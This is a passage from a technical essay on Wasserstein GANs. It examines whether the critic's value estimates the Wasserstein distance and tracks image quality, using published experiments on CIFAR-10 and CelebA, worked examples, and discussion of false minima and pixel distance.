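It was reasonable not to use the critic value here, because an ordinary GAN doesn't have one. The 200 designs also varied the depth and width of the critic as well as the generator, so even the Wasserstein GANs' values would have been hard to compare. But the two gradient-penalty models on CIFAR-10 differed in their optimiser and learning rate. Plotting their critic values beside their Inception Scores would have tested the claim directly, but the paper reports the scores for CIFAR-10 and the loss curve for a different dataset.

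### Which kind of tracking the experiments support

The experiments support the claim that, within a single training run, samples improve as the critic value falls. But they are only examples, and they don't measure how often the claim holds.

The evidence that the critic value can rank separate runs with the same critic design is mostly the researchers' report that they used it successfully. They could have tested this on a small scale, because they compared generators trained against the same critic design and judged the fully connected generator's samples to be worse than the DCGAN's. If the critic value ranks runs correctly, the fully connected generator should also have ended with a higher value. They don't discuss whether it did.

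The experiments don't support comparisons between models whose critics differ in design, and Arjovsky and colleagues cautioned against making them. The experiments also don't test whether the critic's output on a single image measures its quality, because each point on the curves is a difference between averages over many images.

### How the claim spread

The paper quickly drew attention on Reddit's machine learning forum, where Goodfellow joined the discussion, according to a post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The post says that GAN training finally has a number comparable to cross-entropy or accuracy, and that a smaller value means better images. The comparison with accuracy goes too far, because a classifier's accuracy has a fixed scale and means the same thing for any model tested on the same data, while a critic value of 1.2 means little unless you know which critic produced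 it.

Irpan was more careful, calling the correlation "actually huge if it holds up well". He said that even a rough measure of progress might let researchers automate the search for good training settings, which is difficult when a person has to inspect the samples. The correlation didn't surprise him, because a well-trained critic should approximate $K \cdot W_1$, and a small $W_1$ means the distributions are close.

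Irpan also asked whether researchers could compare generators by fixing the critic's design and the clipping range. He hoped the critic's error would then be about the same for every generator and wouldn't affect the ranking. If so, the critic value could replace some of the paid human ratings that researchers collected online. For critics of different designs, he suggested training each against the same frozen generator and comparing their final values to estimate their relative scales. Repeating this with several generators would show whether the estimates stayed the same. These were proposals for experiments, and the 2017 results didn't settle them.

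Other accounts dropped the conditions. Meta Research's announcement repeats that the curves correlate well with sample quality and reproduces the plot of the three runs, but omits the unknown scale, the critic's limited capacity and the statement that this was not yet an evaluation method. Gulrajani and colleagues treat the correlation as a property of the method, although the original paper observed it in a few runs. Their background section says that a Wasserstein GAN has the "desirable property that its value function correlates with sample quality".

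Tutorials and surveys passed the claim on to people who might never read the original paper. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Code a Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Network (WGAN) From Scratch* keeps some of the caution, saying the loss "appears to relate" to image quality, but suggests this may be the method's most important benefit. Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023), in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning*, state without qualification that a lower Wasserstein loss correlates with better images. They add that the method therefore explicitly seeks to minimise the generator's loss, although by their own formulas the generator tries to maximise that quantity. The "lower loss" in their claim makes sense only as the critic value. In the same paragraph they warn that accurately estimating the Wasserstein distance would require prohibitively large batches, but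 they don't connect this to their claim about image quality.

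## Does the critic's value measure the Wasserstein distance?

A trained critic's value is a poor estimate of the Wasserstein distance. When researchers calculated the true distance between two sets of images, ordinary critics' values ranged from less than a tenth of it to about two thirds. An inaccurate value could still track progress if it stayed in proportion to the distance, so it matters where the errors come from and whether they change during training.

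### Four sources of error

By duality, the critic's value equals $W_1$ exactly if the critic has the largest difference in average output between real and generated data of any 1-Lipschitz function, and those averages are taken over the full distributions. In practice, errors enter in four ways. The critic's Lipschitz constant may not be 1 and is usually unknown. The network may be too small to represent the best function. Training stops before the network reaches its own best weights. The averages are computed from finite samples of real and generated data.

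Theoretical work treats these errors separately. *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026), for example, sets separate conditions on how well the critic network can approximate the best function, how closely training approaches the maximum, and how much error comes from averaging over a finite sample of noise instead of its full distribution.

These errors can raise or lower the critic's value. For a given slope limit, a small network and unfinished training can only lower it, while a slope limit above 1 can raise it. Finite samples can also raise it, because a flexible critic can fit accidental differences between two batches. A value close to $W_1$ may therefore mean only that two errors have cancelled out.

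It is hard to finish training the critic while the generator keeps changing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which applies a Wasserstein critic to simulators, calls for training the critic almost to its optimum before each update of the model. A standard Wasserstein GAN updates the critic five times before each generator update.

### How the slope limit scales the value

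A slope limit of $K$ multiplies the largest possible critic value by $K$, and under weight clipping $K$ depends on the critic's design. A layer's slope limit is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models* (Pinetz, Soukup and Pock, 2019) uses the rule that a network's slope is at most the product of its layers' limits. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, all of whose weights are 0.01, has a limit of $0.01 \times 512 = 5.12$. Three such layers can reach a slope of 134, and a fourth raises this to 687. With 64 units per layer, the factor is 0.64, so three layers can reach 0.26 and a fourth lowers the limit further. The same clipping range can allow one critic a slope about 500 times as steep as another's.

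With a gradient penalty, the factor can also change during a run. Suppose that all real images are copies of one picture and all generated images are copies of another, at a distance of $d$. The penalty then checks slopes only on the line between the two pictures. The best critic has the same slope $s$ all along this line, and its loss is $-ds + \lambda(s-1)^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1 + d/(2\lambda)$. With the usual $\lambda = 10$, this gives:

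| True distance | Critic's slope | Critic value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

When the generator reduces the distance by a factor of four, from 40 to 10, the critic's value falls by a factor of eight. The value still falls whenever the distance does, so in this simple case it would rank checkpoints correctly but exaggerate the early progress.

Spectral normalisation, another common way to limit the slope, divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. For convolutional layers, the usual implementation calculates this factor from a rearranged copy of the filters, which can give the wrong value. Pinetz and colleagues found that critics trained this way had slopes above 1, and that the slopes grew with the depth of the network. Their corrected version kept the slopes close to 1. They describe existing methods'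 slopes as different from 1 but "empirically stable", which is enough for comparing a critic's values within a single run.

### Tests on 512 images

Measuring a critic's error requires knowing the true Wasserstein distance. For two finite sets with the same number of images, a computer can find it by pairing each image in one set with a different image in the other so that the average distance between paired images is as small as possible. This gives the batch Wasserstein distance, which may differ a lot from the distance between the distributions the images came from.

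Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, used batch distances to test several kinds of critic on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Besides weight clipping and the gradient penalty, they tested the c-transform, which needs no slope limit. It scores the first set of images, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with the critic $f$ as usual, but derives the score of an image $y$ in the second set from those scores:

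$$f^c(y) = \min_j \big(\|x_j - y\| - f(x_j)\big)$$

The estimate is the mean of $f$ over the first set plus the mean of $f^c$ over the second. By construction, $f(x) + f^c(y)$ never exceeds the distance between $x$ and $y$, so the estimate can't exceed the average distance between paired images, however they are paired. The batch Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average, so the estimate can't exceed it. For a 1-Lipschitz critic, taking the minimum over the whole space gives $f^c = -f$, and the estimate becomes the ordinary critic value.

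A critic can't inflate the c-transform estimate by being steep. In the earlier toy example, half the data is at 0 and half is at 1, and the model puts everything at 0. With $f(x) = x$, the c-transform gives the model's points a score of 0, so the estimate is $0.5 + 0 = 0.5$, the true distance. The steeper critic $f(x) = 3x$ has an ordinary critic value of 1.5, but the c-transform gives the model's points a score of $\min(0,\, 1-3) = -2$, so the estimate falls to $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$.

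For the main comparison, Mallasto and colleagues took two sets of 512 images from each collection and trained critics for 500 updates. The critics were small fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The researchers trained some critics on all 512 images at every update and others on batches of 64, then evaluated both on the full sets.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
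| True batch distance | 12.65 | 24.78 | 43.07 |
| c-transform, trained on 512 | 12.64 | 24.77 | 43.06 |
| Gradient penalty, trained on 512 | 4.21 | 11.10 | 28.17 |
| Gradient penalty, trained on 64 | 1.49 | 3.59 | 10.10 |
| Clipping, trained on 512 | 2.03 | 4.00 | 20.93 |
| Clipping, trained on 64 | 1.08 | 2.34 | 15.20 |

With full-size batches, the gradient-penalty critics' estimates were 33% of the true distance on digits, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CelebA, so no single correction factor would fix all three. Every method ranked the three datasets correctly by distance, but their true distances differ so much that this is an easy test.

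The smaller training batches cut the gradient-penalty estimate for CIFAR-10 from 11.10 to 3.59. Part of the reason may be that 500 updates on batches of 64 use each image only about 62 times, while 500 updates on the full sets use each image 500 times. The size of the evaluation batches hardly mattered. The critic that scored 11.10 on the full sets averaged 11.04 on batches of 64, because averaging a fixed function over smaller batches adds noise but no systematic error.

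Five hundred updates is also very short. In a longer run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, the estimates from clipping and the gradient penalty hadn't fully converged after 15,000 updates, whereas the c-transform converged quickly. However, the c-transform has a head start, because even an untrained critic that outputs 0 for every image gives an estimate equal to the average distance from each image in the second set to its nearest neighbour in the first, while an ordinary critic that outputs 0 everywhere gives an estimate of 0. The table therefore partly measures how fast the methods learn.

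### Which distance should a critic report?

A second test by Mallasto and colleagues is harder to interpret. They split each collection into two halves and trained critics on 500 pairs of 64-sample batches, with one batch in each pair from each half. They then compared the critics' values on new batches with the true distances between those batches. For CIFAR-10, the average error was 27.14 with the gradient penalty, 27.26 with clipping and 1.53 with the c-transform.

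These errors are about as large as the batch distances, so the gradient-penalty and clipping critics' estimates must have been near zero. If the split was random, the true distance between the distributions is also close to zero, since both halves come from the same collection. The batch distance is large because any 64 images differ from any other 64. A critic can learn this difference only by memorising individual images, which doesn't help on new batches.

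The c-transform gets the batch distance right because it compares the images in the two new batches directly. That doesn't necessarily make it better at estimating the distance between the distributions. The same problem affects the 512-image tests to some extent, since both sets again came from one collection. But in those tests the critics were trained and evaluated on the same images, so a perfect critic could have reached the batch distance.

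An ordinary critic may also fail by showing a difference that doesn't exist. With a convolutional gradient-penalty critic on CelebA, the average error in the second test was 96, about twice the batch distance. The error counts only underestimates, so the critic's value must have been negative in some runs. In those runs, the critic had learned to score one half higher, but the other half scored higher on new images.

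### Longer training

To avoid batch sampling, Pinetz and colleagues drew two sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained each critic on all 1,000 images at every update. With a gradient penalty, the critic's estimate depended on the learning rate and the penalty weight $\lambda$, and still hadn't converged after 30,000 updates. They think this sensitivity explains why critic values often swing widely during the first 10,000 generator updates. Slow convergence also means that values from two runs with different settings can differ because one critic has learned faster.

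In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues ran a longer test that was closer to ordinary GAN training. They fixed two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, as if the generator had been frozen, and trained gradient-penalty critics on batches of 64 for 300,000 updates. They also varied the learning rate, batch size, penalty weight and network design.

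They divided each critic's value by the largest slope they found on the lines between the two sets, to remove the factor $K$. The true distance was 41.21, and the corrected estimates were about a tenth of that. (Larger samples should lower the true distance, but it was only 24.78 in the smaller test, so the two teams probably scaled pixel values differently.) Estimating the distance is even harder during GAN training, because a critic typically gets no more than ten updates before the generator changes.

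The correction is strict. If a critic's slope is near 1 almost everywhere but 5 at one point, the correction divides its whole value by 5. Stanczuk and colleagues consider their approach conservative, because the true slope limit can only be higher than the largest slope they found, which would make the fully corrected estimate even lower. This is a good argument against reading the value as $W_1$, but we learn less from it about whether the uncorrected value, which is what people plot, falls as the distance does.

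If both sets were random draws from CIFAR-10, most of the 41.21 again comes from accidental differences between individual images. To capture these, a critic would have to memorise which of 20,000 images belongs to which set. A critic trained on small batches may fail to do this even if it picks up systematic differences well.

A second experiment by the same team avoids much of this problem. They trained a full Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty on two-dimensional points drawn from a mixture of eight Gaussians. With 1,000 points from each distribution, the distance can be computed fairly accurately in this setting, so they could track the true $W_1$ throughout training. At the end, the true $W_1$ was 6.92 times the slope-corrected loss, so the critic gave a poor estimate even with simple data and plentiful samples.

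The factor of 6.92 may overstate the error somewhat, since even two sets of 1,000 points drawn from the same mixture are a small distance apart. This matters most at the end of training, when the generator is close to the data. The loss could still track the distance if the ratio stayed about the same throughout the run.

### Why more samples barely help

Calculating the distance between batches exactly, as the c-transform nearly does, avoids the problems with the critic's slope and training. The sampling error remains, and in high dimensions it falls very slowly as the batches grow. For $d$-dimensional data and batches of $n$ samples, the expected difference between the batch distance and the true distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$.

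The error in a Wasserstein distance estimated from samples shrinks slowly in high dimensions because transport has to match individual points, and the typical distance to the nearest available point depends on how densely the samples fill the space. Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving the error therefore takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many samples.

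The relevant dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data, not the number of pixels. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point for generative models in general. For the generated samples, the rate at which the error shrinks with more samples depends on the number of noise variables, and the size of the error also depends on how much the generator stretches distances between noise vectors. You can reduce this error by generating more samples, but the supply of real images is limited.

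Pope and colleagues' estimates for CelebA range from 9 to 26 dimensions. Halving the error would take 512 times as many images at 9 dimensions and 67 million times as many at 26. At 43 dimensions, their highest estimate for ImageNet, it would take about 9 trillion times as many.

Stanczuk and colleagues tested the rate on a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions. They repeatedly drew two samples from this distribution and calculated the batch distance between them. The true distance was zero, but the batch distance was far from zero even with 10,000 points in each sample. Extrapolating from samples of at most 10,000 points, they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require more than $10^{20}$ samples and an error of 0.01 more than $10^{40}$. The jump between these figures matches the formula, since dividing the error by 10 in 20 dimensions takes $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

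A critic network faces this problem in a slightly different form. Given the best critic, you could estimate its average outputs from $n$ samples with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension, so 100 times as many samples would cut the error to a tenth. But it is difficult to find the best critic from samples.

A limited critic can also be less sensitive to sampling error. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) expresses the distance between a sample and its source as the largest error that any 1-Lipschitz function makes when the sample average replaces the true one. A small network can represent fewer functions, so the largest error among them is smaller, but it may also miss real differences between the distributions. The slow rate therefore rules out accurate estimates by direct matching, but it doesn't show that a critic's value is mostly noise.

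Regularised transport involves a similar trade-off. It adds a term that favours spreading each point's mass over many destinations, and with enough regularisation the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the 20-dimensional test, Stanczuk and colleagues got a value close to zero from only 500 samples. But strong regularisation moves the quantity away from $W_1$ towards maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on average similarities between samples.

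### The distance that a gradient penalty computes

Although the critics in the image tests mostly underestimated the Wasserstein distance, a perfect critic with a gradient penalty would, in theory, overestimate it. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, proved that the penalised objective has the same optimal value as a different transport problem, called congested transport.

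In ordinary transport, the cost of moving a unit of mass depends only on where it starts and where it ends. In congested transport, it also depends on how much other mass uses the same route, as in a busy city. With $\lambda$ as in the critic loss, moving one more unit of mass a short way through a place $x$ costs, per unit of distance,

$$1 + \frac{i(x)}{2\lambda\,\sigma(x)}$$

where $i(x)$ is the traffic there and $\sigma(x)$ is how densely the penalty's random checkpoints cover that place. Frequent checks make congestion cheaper. Where mass moves, the perfect critic's slope equals this cost, so it exceeds 1 and is steepest where traffic is heavy and checks are rare.

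In the simplest case, the example of two pictures, all the mass travels along one line of length $d$, so the traffic is 1 and the density of checkpoints is $1/d$. The cost is $1 + d/(2\lambda)$, which equals the slope calculated earlier. Subtracting the penalty from the critic value leaves $d + d^2/(4\lambda)$. At a distance of 40, this is 80, compared with 120 before the subtraction.

For more general distributions, Milne and Nachman proved that the optimum of the penalised objective is at least

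$$W_1\Big(1 + \frac{C}{\lambda}W_1\Big)$$

for some positive constant $C$. It always exceeds $W_1$ unless the distributions are identical, and increasing $\lambda$ closes the gap no faster than $1/\lambda$. The excess also grows with the distance itself, so the penalty doesn't simply multiply $W_1$ by a constant.

The theorem assumes a perfect critic, unlimited data, and that both distributions have densities. A generator with fewer noise inputs than pixels produces a distribution without a density. The theorem also covers a one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above 1, whereas the usual penalty also applies to slopes below 1. It therefore describes the optimum of the training objective, and an actual critic can fall far short of this. Milne and Nachman note that earlier experiments on simple discrete problems had found overestimates, as the theorem predicts.

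Overestimates also occur when training on images. Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on CelebA for 50,000 generator updates and compared the critic value with the true distance between the current batches. The c-transform followed the true distance closely, although its generator produced blurry faces. The gradient-penalty and clipping critics were less accurate, and the researchers attribute their large values to failures to enforce the slope limit. With a simpler, fully connected critic, the values fluctuated much more, even as the true distance fell consistently. Errors in both directions make the critic value harder to use for tracking than a steady underestimate would, because the value can change when the true distance hasn't.

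Newer papers vary in how fully they account for this. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) introduces the gradient penalty as a way to "strictly enforce" the slope limit, then calls it a soft constraint that "ensures" the critic approximates the Wasserstein distance. In physics, *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (2026) likewise treats the difference in the critic's mean scores as an estimate of that distance. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* calls the gradient penalty the currently preferred solution but says that the way to impose the slope limit "remains unsatisfactory". Even a perfectly enforced limit wouldn't be enough because, as Zhao points out, it doesn't guarantee that the network has found the best critic.

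### Wrong distance, useful direction

A benchmark from 2022 avoids the sampling problem by constructing pairs of distributions with a known $W_1$, even for images. Each pair starts with one distribution and a 1-Lipschitz function $f$. Moving each point of that distribution along a ray on which $f$ falls with slope 1, the steepest allowed, produces the second distribution. For example, if $f$ is the distance to a fixed point, every point moves straight towards that fixed point.

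Suppose the points move an average distance of $D$. These moves are one possible transport plan, so $W_1$ is at most $D$. Because $f$ falls by the distance each point moves, its mean output differs by $D$ between the two distributions, so $W_1$ is also at least $D$ and must equal it. This argument works in any number of dimensions and also gives the best critic's gradient at each point, which is the direction of the ray.

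The benchmark tested the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, regularised transport and other common methods. None of them estimated $W_1$ reliably in high dimensions. But on face images, the gradients of gradient-penalty critics had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true gradients. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near 0.

A Wasserstein GAN can learn from a critic whose value is an inaccurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance, partly because the generator's updates use the critic's gradient at each generated image, not its value. Multiplying the critic by 3 triples its value but leaves the direction of every gradient unchanged. This affects the generator much like a higher learning rate, and some optimisers, including RMSProp, largely cancel it out. Good samples are therefore no evidence that the critic's value is accurate.

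But the benchmark's distributions are artificial. One is a copy of the other with its points shifted along prescribed rays, while a real generator can blur textures, omit whole kinds of images or produce objects that don't exist. The distributions also stay fixed while the critic trains, and a critic trained against a changing generator may have less accurate gradients.

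## Would the exact Wasserstein distance be a good measure of image quality?

The exact Wasserstein distance would probably not be a good measure of image quality if the distance between two images is the difference between their pixels. In several experiments, blurry averages of faces scored better than sharp faces, even when researchers calculated the distance exactly. This happens partly because small batches of real images are far apart from each other, and partly because pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two pictures look. A critic that estimated $W_1$ perfectly might therefore measure sample quality no better than an inaccurate one.

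### Accurate critics, blurry faces

When Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on CelebA, the c-transform estimated the Wasserstein distance between batches more accurately than the gradient penalty did, but it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of groups of people. The gradient penalty gave the best images. The researchers called the result surprising and asked whether this distance is the right quantity for generative modelling at all.

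Their weight-clipped critic also estimated the distance inaccurately, but its generator hadn't produced anything meaningful by the end of training. An inaccurate estimate is therefore not enough to get good images.

Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA with a network based on StyleGAN, a later design known for realistic faces. The c-transform again produced blurry faces and the gradient penalty produced realistic ones, so the blur isn't limited to the older DCGAN networks.

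### Why averages beat real images in small batches

For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and batches of one sample each, the batch distance is the distance between two points. In each coordinate, the difference between two independent samples has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 200 and the distance is about 14.1. The distance from a sample to the mean is only about $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

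A generator that always outputs the mean therefore gets a better average score than a perfect generator, 10 against 14.1. The true distances rank them correctly, with a $W_1$ of 0 for the perfect generator and about 10 for the constant one.

Larger batches improve the perfect generator's score, because each real sample can be paired with a closer generated one, while the constant generator's score stays at about 10. In a few dimensions, the perfect generator soon scores better as the batch grows, but in many dimensions even the best pairing matches points that are far apart. At the batch size that Stanczuk and colleagues used, the constant generator scored better than the perfect one once the Gaussian had more than about 15 dimensions.

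They found the same reversal with faces. They fixed one batch of images and calculated its average distance from 100 random batches of CelebA photographs, with these results:

| Fixed batch | Average batch distance from real faces |
|---|---|
| Real faces | 50.67 |
| The average face, repeated | 47.91 |
| Cluster centres | 39.44 |

The repeated average face has no variety, yet it scores 5% better than real photographs, and the cluster centres score 22% better. Stanczuk and colleagues call such solutions false minima, because a generator that minimises the batch distance would move towards them and away from the real data.

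The cluster centres come from geometric k-medians, a method that picks $k$ points to minimise the average distance from each data point to its nearest chosen point. This is also a Wasserstein problem. Suppose a model can produce only $k$ different images. Turning the data into the model's output means moving every photograph to one of those images, and the shortest move is to the nearest one. $W_1$ therefore can't be lower than the average distance from a photograph to its nearest image. It equals that average if the model produces each image in proportion to the share of photographs nearest to it. The $k$ images that minimise $W_1$ are therefore the k-medians solution.

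Each centre is a weighted average of the photographs in its cluster, which makes it blurry. A batch of 64 generated images is also a distribution on 64 points, so the theorem suggests why accurate batch distances lead to averaged faces. It doesn't quite prove this, because the theorem is about the distance to the whole dataset, with centres weighted by cluster size. Training uses a new random batch each time and weights all images in a batch equally. Stanczuk and colleagues left the extension to random batches for later work, so the evidence for batches is the measurement on CelebA.

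### Biased gradients

In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) had already found a false minimum in a much simpler problem, equivalent to learning how often a coin lands heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model's probability of heads is $\theta$. If heads and tails are a distance of 1 apart, the true $W_1$ is $|0.6 - \theta|$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.6$. Now suppose training compares the model with one toss at a time. The distance is $1-\theta$ after heads and $\theta$ after tails, so on average it is

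$$0.6(1-\theta) + 0.4\,\theta = 0.6 - 0.2\,\theta$$

The average distance from single tosses is lowest at $\theta = 1$. A model that always predicts heads scores 0.40, while the correct model scores 0.48. At $\theta = 0.8$, the true distance rises with $\theta$ at a slope of 1, but the average slope from single tosses is −0.2, so gradient descent pushes $\theta$ further from its true value.

More tosses per batch would fix this particular coin, but Bellemare and colleagues proved that for every batch size there is some coin and some model for which the gradient's bias is at least $2e^{-2}$, or about 0.27. For every batch size there is also a coin with two possible outcomes for which the best-scoring model produces only one. With batches of 64, for example, an outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from about 53% of batches ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$), so the model with the lowest average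 distance never produces it, which in a GAN would be mode dropping.

The effect also appeared in a practical task, in which a network predicted the year a song came out. Training on the sample Wasserstein distance gave significantly worse predictions than training on the alternative that Bellemare and colleagues proposed, the Cramér distance. For data with several dimensions, its counterpart is the energy distance:

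$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent real samples, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent generated ones. The last two terms correct for the spread within each distribution. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, the perfect generator scores $28.2 - 14.1 - 14.1 = 0$. The generator that always outputs the mean scores about $20 - 14.1 - 0 = 5.9$, so the energy distance ranks the two correctly.

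It is less clear whether biased gradients affect ordinary Wasserstein GANs. The theorem applies to a distance recalculated for each sample, whereas a GAN's critic keeps its weights between batches and so can learn from many of them. Bellemare and colleagues only conjectured that the bias remains in this case.

A later experiment suggests that training with a critic can avoid the false minima of the batch distance. Elnekave and Weiss (2025), in *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, used discrete generators, which draw their noise from a fixed list of vectors. A generator with 1,000 noise vectors can produce at most 1,000 images, so a computer can calculate its exact $W_1$ from the training set. They trained such generators on sets of 1,000 simple images with a gradient penalty, a fully connected critic and batches of 64. The generators copied the training images,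 which is the best solution for the full distance. If the batch distance had controlled training, they should have produced blends. The datasets were small, but the result suggests that false minima are mainly a danger for methods that calculate the batch distance directly, such as the c-transform.

### The trouble with pixel distance

Even with perfect sampling, the Wasserstein distance would depend on how we measure the distance between two images. In $W_1$ as GAN researchers use it, this is the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

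Suppose a 64 by 64 image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. A plain grey image differs from the original by only 0.5 at every pixel, which gives a distance of 32. The shifted stripes look almost the same as the original to a person, but their pixel distance from it is twice that of the grey image.

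The same thing can happen with photographs. Stanczuk and colleagues show examples from ImageNet in which a slightly altered photograph is further from the original than a completely different photograph. A change of lighting can also put two pictures of the same person far apart. The researchers chose their examples for being absurd, so the examples show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

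The stripes also suggest why pixel distance favours blur. A generator that draws fine detail in slightly the wrong place can have a larger $W_1$ than one that leaves the detail out. With unlimited samples, $W_1$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a perfect generator would still score better than a blurry one. The objection is about how $W_1$ ranks imperfect generators, and in practice all generators are imperfect.

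Elnekave and Weiss compared two models of 70,000 face photographs, each able to produce only 10,000 different images. One, a discrete version of the efficient GAN design FastGAN, produced sharp, realistic faces. For the other, they minimised $W_1$ directly by repeatedly finding the optimal transport plan between the generated images and the photographs, then moving each generated image to the geometric median of the photographs assigned to it. These faces were blurry, but their exact $W_1$ was about 7,690, against 18,200 for the GAN.

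The blur follows from a theorem in the same paper. When there are fewer generated images than photographs, every generated image at a local minimum of $W_1$ is a blend of several photographs, in this case at least seven. If the model can produce as many images as there are photographs, the best solution is to copy them all, which gives a distance of zero. A low exact distance from the training set can therefore come from blending or from memorising. The comparison covers the full sets, so random batches can't explain the preference for blurry faces. But the limit of 10,000 images contributes to it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pixel distance.

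### The Sinkhorn test

Stanczuk and colleagues used the Sinkhorn divergence to test whether sampling was the main cause of the blur. This divergence is a form of regularised transport, corrected to be zero for identical distributions. With strong regularisation, it needs far fewer samples than $W_1$.

They first trained a GAN with a strongly regularised version of the c-transform, but the faces still looked like k-medians centres. They then removed the critic, calculated the Sinkhorn divergence between each pair of batches, and trained the generator on its gradient. The faces were blurry and lacked variety at all four regularisation strengths, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

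The second version rules out a badly trained critic as the cause. Regularisation is also an unlikely cause, since Mallasto and colleagues had noticed that the plain c-transform produces the same kind of blur. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the cause is pixel distance.

The test supports the conjecture only indirectly. Regularisation strong enough to ease the sampling problem also makes the quantity differ more from $W_1$, so we can't see from any setting how $W_1$ would behave with accurate sampling. A more direct test would keep the method the same and replace pixel distance with a distance that agrees better with human perception.

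### Do Wasserstein GANs work because they fail?

Stanczuk and colleagues argue that Wasserstein GANs produce good images because their critics don't approximate the Wasserstein distance. They suggest that a flexible critic can learn a better notion of similarity than pixel distance.

Stanczuk and colleagues show experimentally that good images don't require an accurate batch distance, and that minimising an accurate one can produce bad images. It is harder to show that inaccuracy causes the good images, because replacing a gradient-penalty critic with the c-transform changes more than the estimate's accuracy. It also changes the gradients the generator receives and removes the limit on the critic's slope, and any of these changes could affect the samples. Stanczuk and colleagues also report that limiting the slope improved both an ordinary GAN and a Wasserstein GAN on a simple task. They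 cite a large comparison in which ordinary GANs came close to Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty once both had well-chosen training settings.

The claim also depends on which distance the critic fails to compute. Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that good generators succeed because the critic doesn't approximate the batch distance well. This is more plausible than the broader claim in their title, because the batch distance has false minima, unlike the distance between the full distributions. Nobody has trained a generator on an accurate value of the full distance for real images, so we don't know what its samples would look like.

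The 2022 benchmark is some evidence against the broader claim. Its critics gave inaccurate values but roughly recovered the direction in which $W_1$ falls. This result comes only from artificial pairs of distributions.

Elnekave and Weiss offer a different explanation, in which the critic does compute a Wasserstein distance, but between small patches of images. They start with a simplified convolutional critic that scores every patch of an image and averages the scores. The difference between its mean outputs on real and generated images is the difference between their mean patch scores, so training it compares the distributions of patches and ignores how the patches fit together. For a critic that weights patches by their position, they prove that the objective is an upper bound on the distance between real and generated patches at any given location.

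They tested this on the two models of 10,000 faces, using an approximation that averages one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over random directions. A lower number is better in both columns:

| Model | Whole-image $W_1$ | Patch distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp faces from the GAN | 18,200 | 0.056 |
| Blurry faces from direct minimisation | 7,690 | 0.099 |

The blurry faces have a lower whole-image distance than the sharp ones but a higher patch distance. Patch distances were similarly low, from 0.033 to 0.058, for all six GANs measured, including two with ordinary continuous noise.

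With fully connected critics, by contrast, the small discrete GANs came close to the lowest possible whole-image $W_1$ and produced blends or copies. This supports Stanczuk and colleagues' view that whole-image distance is a bad target, but contradicts the idea that Wasserstein GANs can't minimise it. The theorems cover simplified critics, and real convolutional critics can combine information from larger areas. Still, the patch explanation accounts for the sharp images without relying on a lucky failure.

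### Would better features help?

The patch results show that changing what the distance compares can reverse a ranking. However, a low patch distance doesn't guarantee a coherent picture. In small experiments, generators that matched only patch distributions kept the fine detail but lost the overall structure.

Another option is to compare images through the internal features of a trained classifier. Stanczuk and colleagues proposed a transport distance on features from VGG, an image-recognition network, but only as future work. If nearby features correspond to similar-looking images, such a distance would largely answer the objection to comparing pixels. But it would only reflect differences that the features capture, so two images with the same features would count as identical however different they looked.

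Better features don't remove the problem with small batches. If the features vary in many independent directions, a batch that repeats the average feature vector can still be closer to real batches than another real batch is. This false minimum may be harder for a generator to reach than the one in pixel space, because an average feature vector may not correspond to any image, while the average of many photographs is always a valid image. But images with unusually typical features could still score too well.

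One safeguard is to measure the distance between two separate, equally sized batches of real images. On CelebA, this distance was 50.67 in pixel space. If a generator's samples score 45 on the same measure, they are closer to a real batch than another real batch is, which is a reason to suspect averaging.

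## When does the critic's value follow sample quality, and when does it stop?

The critic's value measures how much difference between real and generated data one network can detect at one moment in training. It follows sample quality when the generator changes a lot and the critic's ability to detect differences changes little. Researchers have recorded two runs in which the value stayed flat, one while the samples got better and the other while they got worse. The value can also be low when the samples lack variety.

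### A critic that lags behind

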